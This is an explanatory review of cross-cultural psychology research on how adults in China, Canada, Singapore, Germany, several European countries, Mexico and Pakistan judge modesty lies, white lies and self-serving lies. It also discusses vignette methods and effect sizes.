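# When Adults Judge Lying Acceptable: Evidence from Different Cultures

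## The kinds of lie studied and how acceptability is measured

Cross-cultural research on lying compares how people in different countries judge lies and how willing they say they are to tell them. Most of it comes from psychology and communication research. Researchers usually give the same short stories to people in two or more countries and ask how good or bad it was for a character to lie. The stories deal with everyday situations, such as praising an ugly scarf, denying having given money to charity, or hiding a theft.

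Whether people in group-minded societies tolerate more lying than people in individualistic societies, as popular accounts of this research suggest, depends a good deal on which lie the researchers described and which question they asked about it.

### What a lie is

Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the traditional definition has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. A statement that meets these conditions is a lie even if nobody believes it. An honest mistake is not a lie, and neither is a true statement chosen to mislead. For example, if you met an old boyfriend last night and someone asks whether you have seen him, answering "he's been ill for two weeks" is misleading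 but, if true, not a lie.

White lies meet all four conditions, since the speaker wants the listener to believe the compliment, but some polite formulas may not meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home". If the servant expects the visitor to understand only that the moment is inconvenient, the servant isn't trying to deceive the visitor. This matters for comparisons between countries because a phrase understood as a polite formula in one place may sound like a sincere claim in another.

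Some researchers study the wider category of deception, which also includes leaving things out, changing the subject and being deliberately vague. Their findings about deception may not hold for false statements alone.

### Four kinds of lie

Researchers mostly sort lies by who benefits. The National Communication Association's *Culture and Deception* (2008) divides them into lies that benefit the speaker and lies that benefit someone else. Cross-cultural studies need a finer division because a lie can help someone else in different ways.

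People tell white lies to spare the listener's feelings or to be polite, such as telling a friend that her new haircut looks great when they think it doesn't. The honest alternative is a blunt truth, such as "I don't think it suits you."

A modesty lie denies or plays down the speaker's own good deed or achievement. For example, a man gives money anonymously to a colleague in trouble and says no when someone asks whether it was him. Saying yes would have been an immodest truth. Ma, Chen and Yik (2026), in *When Honesty Meets Modesty*, define such lies as understating an accomplishment relative to peers. Modesty lies are unusual among the kinds of lie studied because the speaker gives up credit, and often the truth would hurt no one.

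Group-protecting lies benefit or shield a friend or a group, such as a family or team. Researchers also call them collective lies or blue lies. In Scientific American's *How the Science of “Blue Lies” May Explain Trump’s Support*, the University of Toronto psychologist Kang Lee gives the example of lying about your team's cheating in a game.

A self-serving lie brings the speaker some gain or hides the speaker's misdeed. For example, an employee who took cash from the till might say she never touched it, when telling the truth would mean confessing.

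These kinds of lie overlap. *The Ways We Lie* points out that people sometimes tell white lies to protect themselves from looking callous. In Lee's example of a blue lie, the liar belongs to the team and may share in a win that comes at the opponents' expense, so Lee places blue lies between generous white lies and selfish ones. Two studies of "lies for the group" can therefore present participants with quite different acts, one a harmless cover story for a friend and the other a fraud on outsiders, so it helps to check which story each study used before relying on the label.

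### How a vignette study works

A vignette is a short written or filmed story whose details the researcher controls. For example, Anna's friend might give her a scarf for her birthday that Anna thinks is ugly. When the friend asks whether she likes it, Anna says she loves it.

The participant first says whether Anna's answer was the truth or a lie. This checks that the participant understood the story, and researchers may drop the ratings of anyone who gets it wrong. The participant then rates how good or bad the answer was on a seven-point scale: very bad (-3), bad (-2), somewhat bad (-1), neither good nor bad (0), somewhat good (+1), good (+2) or very good (+3). Next, the participant imagines that Anna truthfully told her friend she does not like the scarf, and rates that answer on the same scale. Half the participants rate the lie first and the other half rate the truth first, so that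 the order does not bias the results.

A participant's rating of the lie shows how far they condemn or approve of it, and the gap between that rating and their rating of the blunt truth shows which answer they prefer. Someone who gives the lie +1 and the truth -1 prefers the lie, while someone who gives the lie -1 and the truth +2 prefers the truth. A participant may also give a white lie a mildly negative score and still think the truth would have been worse.

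To compare countries, the researchers translate the story and have a second translator translate it back, to catch shifts in meaning. They may also change the characters' names to ones common in each country. Everyone then judges roughly the same event, which would be impossible if participants described lies from their own lives. The researchers can also change one detail at a time, such as making the giver a stranger instead of a friend, to see whether the ratings change.

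The method has limitations. Participants have nothing at stake, and a four-sentence story leaves out details such as how close the friends are or whether Anna will have to wear the scarf. People in different countries may fill in these details differently. Studies also often use only a few stories. A "white lie" score may be the average of two ratings, say one for a gift and one for a remark about someone's appearance, which is weak evidence about white lies in general.

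Some studies use methods other than written stories and a scale from bad to good. *Differences in the Evaluation of Prosocial Lies* (2019) compared Canadian, Chinese and German adults by showing them filmed conversations about ten seconds long, each ending in a white lie, a blunt truth or some other kind of reply. The researchers filmed each scene with the two actors as a couple, as friends, and as boss and employee. Ma and colleagues asked participants which of two characters, one truthful and one lying, was friendlier and which they would share a secret with. These questions measure judgments of the person, which can differ from judgments of the statement.

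### Four different questions

Researchers and reporters often write that people in some country "accept" lying. The word can cover answers to at least four questions.

One measure is whether participants consider the statement a lie at all. In the scarf story, this is a simple check. In other studies it is the main question, as when communication researchers ask participants to rate how deceptive a message is. The National Communication Association describes an item in which someone asks for an opinion on a co-worker's awful clothes and gets the reply "When is lunch?" Participants judge whether this evasive reply is deceptive.

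The scale from very bad to very good is meant to measure whether the lie is morally acceptable. This is separate from whether Anna lied, since a person can be certain that she did and see nothing wrong with it.

*Differences in the Evaluation of Prosocial Lies* asked "How polite is the speaker's response?" and "How socially appropriate is the speaker's response?", each on a scale from 1 to 5. It asked about the two separately because a polite reply does not always suit the occasion. If an employee asks her manager for a frank opinion of a draft before it goes to a client, warm praise for a bad draft is polite, but many people would call it inappropriate.

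Finally, researchers can ask participants what they would do themselves. The same study included a yes-or-no question, "Would you respond in a similar way?" *Deception* (Bai, 2000), which compared Chinese and American responses, used separate ratings for the likelihood of telling a lie, its acceptability and the likelihood of feeling shame. Testing how well people's predictions match their behavior requires a different kind of study.

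A person's judgment of the same lie can depend on which question they are asked. Somebody might say, without contradiction, that Anna lied, that lying was somewhat bad, that it was very polite, and that they would have done the same. Two studies can therefore seem to disagree when they only asked different questions. For example, adults in one country may rate white lies as more appropriate than adults in another country do, but no better morally.

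### How to read the ratings

The basic result in most of these studies is a difference between two averages, or means. If, for example, adults in country A gave Anna's lie an average rating of +0.3 and adults in country B gave it -0.3, the mean difference would be 0.6, a little over half a step on the seven-point scale. Both averages are close to "neither good nor bad", so a report that A "approves" and B "disapproves" would be true but would make the gap sound much wider than it is. The same difference could also separate -1.4 from -2.0, in which case adults in both countries would condemn the lie, and those in the more lenient country would only condemn it less severely.

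How much a difference of 0.6 matters also depends on how far people in the same country disagree with each other. Partial eta squared is a common way of expressing this. It is the share of the variation in ratings that goes with one factor, such as country, once the other factors in the analysis are set aside:

partial eta squared = variation tied to the factor ÷ (variation tied to the factor + unexplained variation)

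Partial eta squared ranges from 0 to 1. If the groups in A and B are equally large and each has a standard deviation (how widely individual ratings scatter around their average) of 1.2, the difference of 0.6 gives a partial eta squared of about 0.06. Country then accounts for roughly 6% of the variation, and the rest is variation among people within the same country. If you picked one person at random from each country, the one from A would give the lie the higher rating about two times in three, leaving ties aside. If the standard deviation were 2.4 instead, the same difference would give a partial eta squared of only about 0.015.

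Psychologists often use a rule of thumb from the statistician Jacob Cohen, which calls values near 0.01 small, near 0.06 medium and near 0.14 large. Even a value of 0.14 leaves most of the variation unexplained. The shares for several factors in one study, such as country and age, can add up to more than 1, so they are not parts of a single total.

A difference is usually called statistically significant if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time when no real difference existed. Even a trivial difference can meet this standard in a large sample, so the size of the effect matters too. An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, if people in two countries judge self-serving lies similarly but modesty lies differently, there is an interaction between country and kind of lie, which an average over all lies would hide.

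### Individualism and collectivism

Individualism is the tendency to put personal goals first, while collectivism gives priority to the goals and harmony of one's groups. Researchers usually describe Canada and the United States as individualist and China, Japan and Korea as collectivist. Smith et al. note that versions of this contrast have dominated attempts to describe cultural differences for decades, but that it may be too broad. The survey chapter *Lying in Different Cultures* begins with this contrast and then discusses definitions of lying.

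Cultural values may affect how people judge lying. The National Communication Association explains that where people prize independence, they tend to see a lie as damaging the speaker's own integrity, but where they put relationships first, protecting another person's image can itself be the moral thing to do. Much of this argument depends on face, the public self-image that people try to keep for themselves and for others. A white lie about a friend's haircut, for example, protects the friend's face, which a blunt truth would threaten. For modesty lies in particular, Ma and colleagues point out that Chinese schools teach modesty as a virtue, and they cite a parable about boasting in the official third-grade language textbook.

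This reasoning applies only to lies that smooth relations, belittle the speaker or help the group. It doesn't imply that collectivists will tolerate lying in general, and it gives no reason to judge the employee at the till leniently. But someone who cares a great deal about a group might judge a lie told to one of its members more harshly, because the group depends on trust.

Researchers apply the two terms to either countries or individuals. Some label a whole country and compare averages. Others give each participant a questionnaire, with items on matters such as consulting one's family before a big decision, and test whether people with higher collectivism scores rate lies as more acceptable. Only the second approach tests the proposed explanation directly, because a gap between Canada and China could come from many other differences between them.

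### Where the research came from

The field grew from two lines of work in the 1990s that asked different questions. Communication researchers had mostly studied whether people can detect lies. *Nunch'i and Deception* (Kim, 2008), a thesis comparing Korea and the United States, reviews how some of them began to study culture. In 1994 Aune and Waters compared American Samoans' motives for deceiving others with those of other Americans. Others used Steven McCornack's 1992 theory, which starts from the idea that listeners expect a speaker to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear, and argues that a speaker can deceive by secretly violating any of these expectations. Lapinski tested it in Hawaii in 1995, Murai in Japan in 1998, and Yeung, Levine and Nishiyama in Hong Kong in 1999. These tests centred on how honest or deceptive a message seemed, so they bear more on what people count as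 deception than on what they find acceptable.

Developmental psychologists asked whether lying was right or wrong. For *Chinese and Canadian Children's Evaluations of Lying and Truth Telling* (1997), Lee, Cameron, Xu and colleagues read four brief stories to children aged seven, nine and eleven. In two of the stories a child does a good deed, and in the other two a bad one. A teacher then asks who did it, and the child lies or tells the truth. The good-deed stories were new because they set honesty against modesty. *Cross-cultural studies of veracity*, a research group's page at the University of British Columbia, lists later work, including a 2001 comparison of Chinese and Canadian adults and later studies of lies told for a group.

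Both lines of research relied heavily on comparisons between North America and East Asia, and much of the evidence about adults still does. Because of the developmental work, many of the adults in these studies judged stories about children, and they may well forgive a schoolchild who lies to a teacher about tidying the classroom more readily than a colleague who lies about a donation.

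## Stories about denying a good deed: modesty lies in East Asia and the West

Much of the evidence on lying out of modesty comes from versions of one story. Someone does a good deed without being seen, and another person asks who did it. The doer either admits it, which is honest but may sound like boasting, or lies and says "not me".

### The original studies with children

*Chinese and Canadian Children's Evaluations of Lying and Truth Telling*, by Lee and colleagues, introduced the story of a child who does a good deed and then denies it, such as secretly tidying the classroom and denying it when the teacher asks. *社会变迁中心理与行为的稳定性* (傅 and 李, 2024), a Chinese-language review by Genyue Fu and Kang Lee, who both worked on the original study, describes how the ratings changed with age. Chinese seven-year-olds thought the denial was bad, nine-year-olds leaned towards thinking it good, and eleven-year-olds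 thought it very good. Their approval of admitting the good deed fell over the same ages. Canadian children of every age disapproved of the denial and approved of the truth. Study notes from the education publisher tutor2u add that the two groups judged lies and truths about bad deeds similarly, so the Chinese children were not more tolerant of lying in general.

Mainland schools may have taught the children to answer this way. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2001), in *Taiwan and Mainland Chinese and Canadian children's categorization and evaluation*, added a group from Taiwan. According to 傅 and 李, early moral education in Taiwan stressed honesty but did not include modesty, and Taiwan had also become rich earlier than the mainland. Taiwanese children still followed the mainland pattern, rating the modesty lie negatively at seven and clearly positively at eleven. Children in all three places agreed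 on which statements were lies.

The results from Japan fit the East-West contrast less well. For *Japanese and American Children's Reasoning about Accepting Credit for Prosocial Behavior* (2010), Heyman, Itakura and Lee gave similar stories to 206 children aged seven to eleven. Older children in both countries approved more of the modest liar, according to the review *No good deed goes unpunished*. The Japanese children were more likely than the American children to disapprove of a character who truthfully accepted credit.

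Ancestry alone doesn't seem to explain the pattern. 傅 and 李 also describe a comparison that included Chinese-Canadian children. Those born in Canada answered more like white Canadian children, and among those who had immigrated, children who arrived younger had a weaker preference for modesty.

### Chinese and Canadian adults

Fu, Lee and colleagues (2001), in *Chinese and Canadian Adults’ Categorization and Evaluation of Lie- and Truth-Telling*, extended the comparison to adults. The Canadian adults classed denying a good deed as a lie, but the Chinese adults did not. The Chinese adults also rated the denial positively and telling the truth negatively. The researchers thought both differences reflected how much each culture emphasizes modesty.

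So the Chinese adults did not just condemn the denial less severely than the Canadians did.

Some of the difference between the groups may come from what each counts as a lie, since people who approve of a statement they don't consider a lie don't think they are approving of lying. The adults were also judging children, and might have been less lenient with a colleague.

### Younger and older adults in three countries

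About two decades later, researchers in Canada, Singapore and China surveyed 401 adults using stories about adults. In each country, the younger participants were undergraduates, with an average age of 20 or 21, and the older participants were aged 60 or over and had been recruited at community events. Canada had 73 younger and 61 older participants, Singapore had 69 and 64, and China had 72 and 62.

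Participants judged six stories, two for each of three kinds of lie. In the modesty stories, a character denied having donated money or having won an award. The white lies concerned a disliked gift and someone's appearance, and the self-serving lies covered up a theft and an affair. Participants rated both the lie and the truth in each story from -3 to +3, and the researchers averaged the ratings for the two stories of each kind. The characters shared the participant's gender and country. Some were young and others old, but their age made no significant difference to the ratings.

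Participants correctly identified the statements as truths or lies about 95% of the time, and the researchers analyzed only the ratings from those cases. Unlike the 2001 result, these ratings therefore exclude anyone who did not see the denial as a lie.

The table shows the size of each effect in partial eta squared.

| Statement rated | Age | Country | Differences between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
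| Modesty lie | 0.056 | 0.074 | China more favorable than Canada and Singapore |
| Immodest truth | 0.123 | Not significant | None found |
| White lie | 0.108 | 0.050 | China more favorable than Canada and Singapore |
| Blunt truth | 0.140 | None reported | None reported |
| Self-serving lie | 0.012 | 0.031 | Canada harsher than China, Singapore not clearly different from either |
| Truth about a misdeed | Not significant | 0.112 | Canada most favorable, then Singapore, then China |

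Chinese participants rated modesty lies more favorably than the others did. The country effect of 0.074 is medium by Cohen's rule of thumb.

Singaporeans' ratings of modesty lies did not differ significantly from Canadians', although 84% of the Singaporean students and 94% of the older Singaporeans were ethnically Chinese. Even the ethnically Chinese Singaporeans, analyzed separately, were less accepting of modesty lies than participants in China. This suggests that Chinese tradition isn't always enough to produce approval of these lies, even though it had seemed to be enough for Taiwanese children, who had no modesty lessons at school. The researchers suggested that Singapore's mix of Eastern and Western influences had shaped its norms.

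Ratings of immodest truths did not differ significantly by country. Chinese participants were more lenient towards someone who hid a donation or an award, but showed no sign of being harsher towards someone who admitted to one. This is hard to reconcile with the negative ratings of the truth that Fu and colleagues found in 2001. Attitudes may have changed, or an adult who answers a question about a donation may seem less boastful than a child who claims credit in front of a teacher. The analysis of immodest truths also had about 65 fewer participants than the analysis of modesty lies, which made a small difference harder to detect.

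#### Age compared with country

Age affected ratings of immodest truths, white lies and blunt truths more than country did. In all three countries, older adults viewed blunt and immodest truths more favorably than students did.

For modesty lies, the country effect was slightly larger overall, but the effect of age depended on the country. Older Canadians judged these lies much more harshly than Canadian students did, with an age effect of 0.161. The age effect was 0.076 in Singapore, and in China the two age groups did not differ significantly. The gap between Canada and China was therefore wider among older people, and a survey of students alone would have found a smaller gap.

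Age had an even larger effect on ratings of white lies in China (0.267), more than five times the overall country effect. In China and Canada, students rated white lies slightly positively and older adults rated them slightly negatively. In Singapore, both age groups gave negative ratings that did not differ significantly. Participants with higher collectivism scores approved more of white lies, which accounted for part of China's higher ratings, but collectivism did not predict ratings of modesty lies.

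Participants of all ages condemned self-serving lies. The average rating was -1.90 among younger adults and -1.70 among older adults, and the difference came entirely from the story about the affair. The survey also covered truth-telling, and its largest country effect was for telling the truth about a theft or an affair, which Canadians rated most favorably.

Some of the differences between countries may have causes other than culture. About 43% of the older Canadians had a university degree, compared with 19% of the older Singaporeans, while the older Chinese participants had at most a college or technical qualification. Canadians answered online and Chinese participants on paper. Most of the older Chinese participants lived in cities, so the results may not apply to rural China. Because the researchers surveyed each person only once, they could not tell whether people change their views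 as they age or whether the generations have always differed.

#### Whether Chinese attitudes have changed

傅 and 李 argue that approval of modesty lies has hardly changed during China's economic transformation because it comes from a deep layer of Chinese culture. They compare ratings given by children from 1997 to 2016, so their data provide little direct evidence about adults. The three-country survey gives their argument some support, because its older Chinese participants, who grew up largely before the economic reforms that began in 1978, rated modesty lies about the same as students did.

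*Prototype of Chinese Modesty* cites some signs that modesty is losing favor among younger Chinese people. The survey doesn't show this. If anything, the Chinese students were less favorable to immodest truths than their elders were. Students in Canada and Singapore were also less favorable than their elders, so the age difference probably isn't specific to China.

### Choosing between a truth-teller and a modest liar

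Ma and colleagues used a different method and found less support for modesty lies. They asked Chinese children and university students to compare two people in stories about test scores instead of good deeds. The first two studies used the same 97 children and 49 adults. A later study (Study 2) used a new group of 76 children and 49 adults.

In Study 1A, two characters each get two out of four answers right while their classmates get all four right. One reports the score truthfully and the other claims a perfect score. The truth-teller is both more honest and more modest, and 88% of the adults said this character deserved more praise.

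In Study 1B, two new characters again get two answers right, but this time their classmates get none. One character tells the truth and the other claims to have got everything wrong. The liar is now the modest one, and 90% of the adults recognized this.

Participants then chose which character was warmer, which was more competent, which they would rather socialize with, and which they would rather learn from. Children and adults together still favored the truth-teller on all four measures, but by less than in Study 1A. For warmth, the probability of a typical participant choosing the truth-teller fell from roughly 94% to 65%. Adults did not differ significantly from children on any of the four measures in Study 1B.

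Participants who saw the liar as the more modest character preferred the truth-teller much less strongly than other participants did. In Study 1B, their odds of choosing the truth-teller as the warmer character were about one-twentieth of the other participants' odds.

Because everyone in Study 1B had just read about a boastful liar, the researchers ran Study 2 with people who read only the modest version. As in Study 1B, people tended to choose the truth-teller as warmer, with odds of about 2 to 1, and recognizing the lie as modest weakened this preference.

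Adults' answers about praise were less favorable to the truth-teller. In Study 1B, 51% of adults said the truth-teller deserved more praise, and in Study 2, 63% did. Neither result differed significantly from an even split. When asked which character other people would like more, 37% of adults chose the truth-teller in Study 1B and 59% in Study 2, and again neither result differed significantly from an even split. But the samples were small. With 49 people, a majority must reach about 65% to be statistically significant, so the studies may have missed a moderate preference.

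#### Whether this contradicts the 2001 study

Ma and colleagues mostly measured something different from Fu and colleagues. Their participants chose between people instead of rating statements, and several of the questions favor an honest person almost by definition. One of the four words in the warmth measure was "sincere". One socializing question was which character the participant would share a secret with, and the learning questions were about whose name for an unfamiliar object to adopt. Someone could think a modest denial was good and still choose the truth-teller on all of these.

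The question about praise is closer to what Fu and colleagues asked. If Chinese adults generally think a modesty lie is good and the immodest truth is bad, we would expect most to praise the modest liar, but only about half did in Study 1B, and fewer in Study 2.

The change of story may explain this. Misreporting a test score hides an ability, rather than giving up credit for kindness as hiding a good deed does. Claiming to have got everything wrong when the whole class did might also seem like solidarity with classmates, or just odd. Ma and colleagues suggest that some participants did not see the lie as a clear case of modesty, and that comparing two people side by side may have led participants to give honesty more weight.

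The three-country survey doesn't settle the matter, because its modesty score averages a good deed (the donation) with an achievement (the award). A better test would give the same adults both kinds of story and ask them to rate the statements and choose between the speakers. For now, the claim that Chinese adults prefer modest liars to truth-tellers seems too strong. They may still be more lenient towards modest liars than Canadians are, but Ma and colleagues could not test this because all their participants were Chinese.

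### Japan, Korea and Iran

There is less evidence from outside China, Singapore and North America, and most of it comes from children. 傅 and 李 list Korea among the places where people approve of modesty lies, but the studies they cite for this compared participants from mainland China, Taiwan, Japan, Canada and the United States.

*Cultural differences and moral evaluations of lie- and truth-telling* (Shohoudi Mojdehi, 2019) compared 180 children in Iran with 180 Canadian and 60 Persian-Canadian children, all aged 5 to 11. The children in Iran were more inclined than the Canadian children to rate modesty lies positively, which suggests that approval of these lies is not confined to East Asia. The difference grew with age, much as it had between Chinese and Canadian children. Across the groups, children whose parents relied mainly on asserting their power were less favorable to modesty lies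 than children whose parents relied mainly on explaining and reasoning. These results are weak evidence of Iranian adults' views, given how much older and younger adults differed in Canada.

In *Children's Motives for Admitting to Prosocial Behavior*, Watanabe and Lee (2016) asked schoolchildren in Japan what they would do themselves. The 1,212 pupils whose answers they analyzed imagined that they had wiped the blackboard or closed the windows during a rainstorm, and that the teacher later asked the class who had done it. Willingness to say "I did it" peaked in the fourth grade, at age nine or ten, and then declined. Pupils who chose not to say it may have meant to keep quiet rather than lie.

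The questionnaire also offered several reasons for not admitting the deed, including that the child feared seeming boastful, that admitting it would make the pupil whose job it had been look bad, and that others would think better of a child who didn't tell. A child with the last motive wants credit, so a denial that looks modest may be partly self-serving. The good-deed stories don't usually give the character's motive, and adults in different countries may assume different ones.

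### Public and private denials

An immodest truth may sound more boastful in front of a group than in private. In *Chinese children's moral evaluation of lies and truths*, Fu, Brunet and colleagues (2010) tested this by having the teacher in the story ask about the good deed either in front of the class or in private. They reported that urban children and children of professionally educated parents rated the immodest truth less favorably when the character told it in public. Heyman, Itakura and Lee also varied the setting in their Japanese and American stories, as well as whether the character spoke to a teacher or another child.

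The evidence on whether the audience matters comes from children. In the studies by Ma and colleagues, the characters always described their scores to classmates. The three-country survey varied the characters' ages but not who was listening, so it can't show whether adults would judge a donor who denies donating to a roomful of colleagues differently from one who denies it to a friend.

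## Ratings of white lies told to spare someone's feelings

Unlike most modesty lies, a white lie has the excuse that the truth might hurt someone. Calling a friend's gift of a scarf ugly may hurt the friend, while admitting to an anonymous donation usually hurts nobody. To test how far adults accept this excuse, some researchers compare a white lie with the blunt truth it replaces, and others compare lies told for somebody else with lies told for the speaker's own benefit. People in different countries mostly agree that lying for others is better than lying for oneself, but they disagree about whether a white lie is better than a blunt truth.

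### Canadians, Chinese and Germans judging the same conversations

*Differences in the Evaluation of Prosocial Lies* used filmed conversations to compare white lies directly with blunt truths. The participants were 20 Canadian, 20 Chinese and 20 German adults aged 18 to 35, all living in Canada. The Canadians were native English speakers who had grown up in Canada. The Chinese and German participants had lived in their home countries until at least 18 and had spent no more than two years in Canada.

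Each participant watched 210 clips in English, which took about 75 minutes. The researchers analyzed 42 of these, which came from seven scenes. Each scene had two alternative endings, a white lie and a blunt truth, and three versions with different relationships between the characters. The seven scenes included dialogue that revealed what the speaker really thought, so viewers had a way to tell a false compliment from a sincere one.

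The researchers expected the three groups to agree about politeness, Germans to find blunt truths more appropriate, and Chinese participants to find white lies more appropriate. The first two predictions held, but the Chinese participants did not find white lies more appropriate.

| Question | Canadians | Chinese | Germans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is more polite? | White lie | White lie | White lie |
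| Which is more socially appropriate? | No clear difference | No clear difference | Blunt truth |
| Which would you use more? | No clear difference | No clear difference | Blunt truth |

Germans rated blunt truths about one point higher than white lies on the five-point scale for appropriateness. They were also about 40 percentage points more likely to say they would respond in a similar way when the speaker was blunt than when the speaker told a white lie. Canadians and Chinese leaned the same way on this question, but the differences were not statistically significant.

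#### Why a polite answer can be inappropriate

A false compliment helps the listener save face, and participants from all three countries seem to have recognized this. But it may be inappropriate when the listener wants a frank opinion. The researchers cite a view from linguistics that polite behavior goes beyond what a situation requires.

Participants' predictions about their own behavior followed their ratings of appropriateness. People in all three countries thought the white lies were more polite than the truth, but Germans still expected to tell the truth.

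The researchers attribute the German results to directness, the habit of saying openly what one means. Earlier work had described German speakers as direct, and Chinese and Canadian speakers as more indirect. Directness fits the results better than individualism because Canada and Germany both usually count as individualist, but only the Germans preferred blunt truths. The researchers did not measure how direct each participant was, so this explanation remains untested.

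#### What 60 people living in Canada can show

The lack of a clear preference among the Canadian and Chinese participants is weak evidence that they had none. With 20 people in a group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a preference only if it is fairly large (roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation), so this one could easily have missed a moderate Chinese preference for white lies. The Germans were also about six years older on average than the Chinese participants and had more education, although neither age nor education predicted the ratings.

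The Chinese and German participants judged Canadians, and did so in their second language. The researchers suggest that the Chinese participants may have applied what they believed to be Canadian standards. They had been in Canada for 15 months on average, compared with 7 for the Germans, but time in Canada didn't predict the ratings. Only English-speaking Canadians had taken part in the test of whether viewers could recognize the white lies, so some Chinese or German viewers may have mistaken a false compliment for a real one.

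We think the study is reasonable evidence about how newcomers judge Canadians, which was its purpose, and much weaker evidence about what people in Beijing or Berlin think of white lies told in their own language. This may be why its results differ from the three-country survey, in which adults in China, answering in Mandarin, rated white lies more favorably than Canadians did. That survey also asked whether the lie was good or bad rather than whether it was appropriate.

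### Lies for others and for oneself in seven countries

A larger project compared different lies with each other rather than with blunt truths. Cantarero and Szarota (2017), in *When is a lie more of a lie?*, describe its sample of 1,345 students from Estonia, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden. About two-thirds were women, and the average age was 22. The students read 27 short stories in which a "person A" misleads someone. The word "lie", which can make people judge an act more harshly, never appeared in the stories.

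The researchers sorted the lies by who benefits and by whether the situation belongs to private or working life, which gives four kinds:

- **For oneself, in private life:** person A refuses to help someone by falsely claiming to have a fever.
- **For oneself, at work:** an employee might tell a supervisor that she is busy because she doesn't feel like working extra hours.
- **For someone else, in private life:** person A has planned a surprise romantic evening, learns that their partner wants to see friends, and says there were no plans.
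- **For someone else, at work:** person A tells the boss that a colleague has gone to the toilet, when the colleague is late.

Students in the seven-country study rated the acceptability of lies for others at 3.77 on average and lies for oneself at 2.58, on a seven-point scale. Even the rating for lies told for others was below the midpoint of 4, so the students on average did not quite approve of them. The gap of 1.19 points is about one standard deviation, which is hard to reconcile with the published effect size, an eta squared of 0.02. The averages are probably the better guide to the size of the gap. By comparison, adults in China rated white lies only 0.44 points higher than adults in Canada and Singapore did in the three-country survey, which also used a seven-point scale.

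Average acceptance was almost the same for lies in private life (3.15) and at work (3.20), but the effect of setting depended on whom the lie benefited. Students were most accepting of lies for others in private life, followed by lies for others at work, lies for oneself at work, and lies for oneself in private life. Perhaps people expect both more kindness and more honesty from those close to them, so a generous lie seems better in private life and a selfish one seems worse.

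Only some of the lies for others were white lies. In the story about the romantic evening, the lie is a white lie because it spares the partner a disappointing choice. In the story about the late colleague, the lie protects the group, and the person deceived gains nothing from it. The 3.77 rating therefore measures acceptance of lying for someone's benefit in general, and stories about gifts and haircuts might have received a higher rating.

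#### Differences between the seven countries

In each country, Cantarero and Szarota tested whether students who saw the lies as more intended to help others also judged them morally better. The last column of the table shows the strength of this link. A value of 0.40 means that students who saw the lies as one standard deviation more intended to help others judged them 0.40 standard deviations more favorably.

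| Country | Students | Link between helpful intention and moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 200 | 0.42 |
| Mexico | 211 | 0.40 |
| Ireland | 169 | 0.40 |
| Netherlands | 197 | 0.37 |
| Sweden | 169 | 0.35 |
| Spain | 203 | 0.33 |
| Estonia | 196 | 0.30 |

The link between intentions and students' judgments was statistically significant in all seven countries. Chance could easily produce the difference between Poland and Estonia with samples of this size, so the table is not good evidence that intentions matter more in one of these countries than in another. In five of the countries, how much students thought the liar benefited was not significantly linked to how they judged the lies. The liar's own gain may therefore do little to reduce approval of a lie that helps someone else.

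Who is being lied to may also matter. *The effects of culture and moral foundations on moral judgments* (Dominguez Espinosa, 2021) reports on lies told to a supervisor, using 1,176 participants from the same countries except Ireland. Higher power distance, meaning greater acceptance that some people have more power than others and that one does not question superiors, went with harsher judgments of these lies, including those told for someone else's benefit. Respect for authority as a moral value accounted for the link. This respect was stronger where power distance was higher, and it went with harsher judgments.

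Many societies with high power distance are also collectivist. Even if collectivism makes people more lenient towards kind lies in general, respect for authority may make them less lenient when the listener is their boss.

### Spain and Mexico

Castro, Morales and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Thinking Underlying Cross-Cultural Differences in Deception Acceptability*, compared two of these countries, Spain and Mexico, more closely. They gave participants scenarios that differed in the relationship between the people involved, their gender, the motive for the lie and its consequences. Varying these details in combination let the researchers study how people weigh them together when judging a lie.

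In both countries, participants' judgments followed an additive rule:

acceptability = value of the motive + value of the relationship + value of the other details

Suppose a kind motive raises a rating by two points and lying to a friend instead of a stranger lowers it by one. Under an additive rule, the kind motive adds two points whoever the listener is. If people excused kind lies only among friends, the rule would fail, because the motive's effect would depend on the relationship. The seven-country project found a slight departure from an additive rule, because a private setting made lies for others more acceptable but lies for oneself less acceptable.

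Spanish participants found lies to strangers significantly more acceptable than Mexican participants did. Both groups combined the details in the same way, so they seem to disagree about how much less acceptable a lie becomes when the listener is a stranger. Researchers usually describe Mexico as the more collectivist country, so if collectivists were generally more tolerant of lying, Mexican participants should have found these lies more acceptable.

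### Pakistan, the Middle East and Africa

There is much less evidence from the rest of the world, and some of it comes from studies of slightly different questions. Mubashra and Kausar (2023), in *The Truth About Mendacity*, surveyed 753 people in Pakistan. Participants read situations in which a speaker wanted to gain something (an instrumental motive), look after a relationship (interpersonal) or protect an image (identity). They then rated how honest or deceptive different versions of the speaker's message were.

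Participants rated messages with an instrumental motive as more deceptive than messages with either of the other two motives. Whatever the motive, they rated full disclosure as the most honest and outright falsehood as the most deceptive. Mubashra and Kausar conclude that Pakistanis, whose culture they describe as collectivist, value truth highly and consider indirect messages less honest than fully truthful ones.

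This is some evidence against assuming that people in collectivist societies don't see kind falsehoods as deceptive. It doesn't show whether Pakistanis accept them.

*Toward a Pan-cultural Typology of Deception Motives* draws on accounts from people in Egypt, Guatemala, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United States, who each described a lie they had told or been told. The motives included politeness and protecting others, as well as hiding misdeeds, seeking selfish advantage and malice. White lies are evidently familiar well beyond the countries researchers usually compare, but the participants did not rate how acceptable the lies were. Some samples were small, with 51 people from Pakistan and 29 from Egypt, the only African country included.

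### Is the gap between kind and selfish lies really about motive?

Participants rated lies told for others more favorably than self-serving lies in both the seven-country project and the three-country survey. In the three-country survey, white lies scored close to neutral and self-serving lies scored close to "bad". But researchers often use very different stories for the two kinds of lie. In the three-country survey, for example, the self-serving lies hid a theft and an affair, so participants may have been condemning those acts as much as the lies.

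Cantarero and Szarota ran an experiment that addresses much of this problem. They wrote two versions of each of four stories, one in which someone misled another person for selfish reasons and one in which the same kind of act helped another person. They gave 117 Polish students either the four selfish versions or the four helpful ones. The students rated how good the acts were on a scale from 1 to 7, giving the selfish acts 2.55 and the helpful acts 4.12, a difference of about a point and a half between closely matched stories. The experiment covered only one country and most of the students were women, but the result makes it more likely that motive explains a good part of the gap elsewhere.

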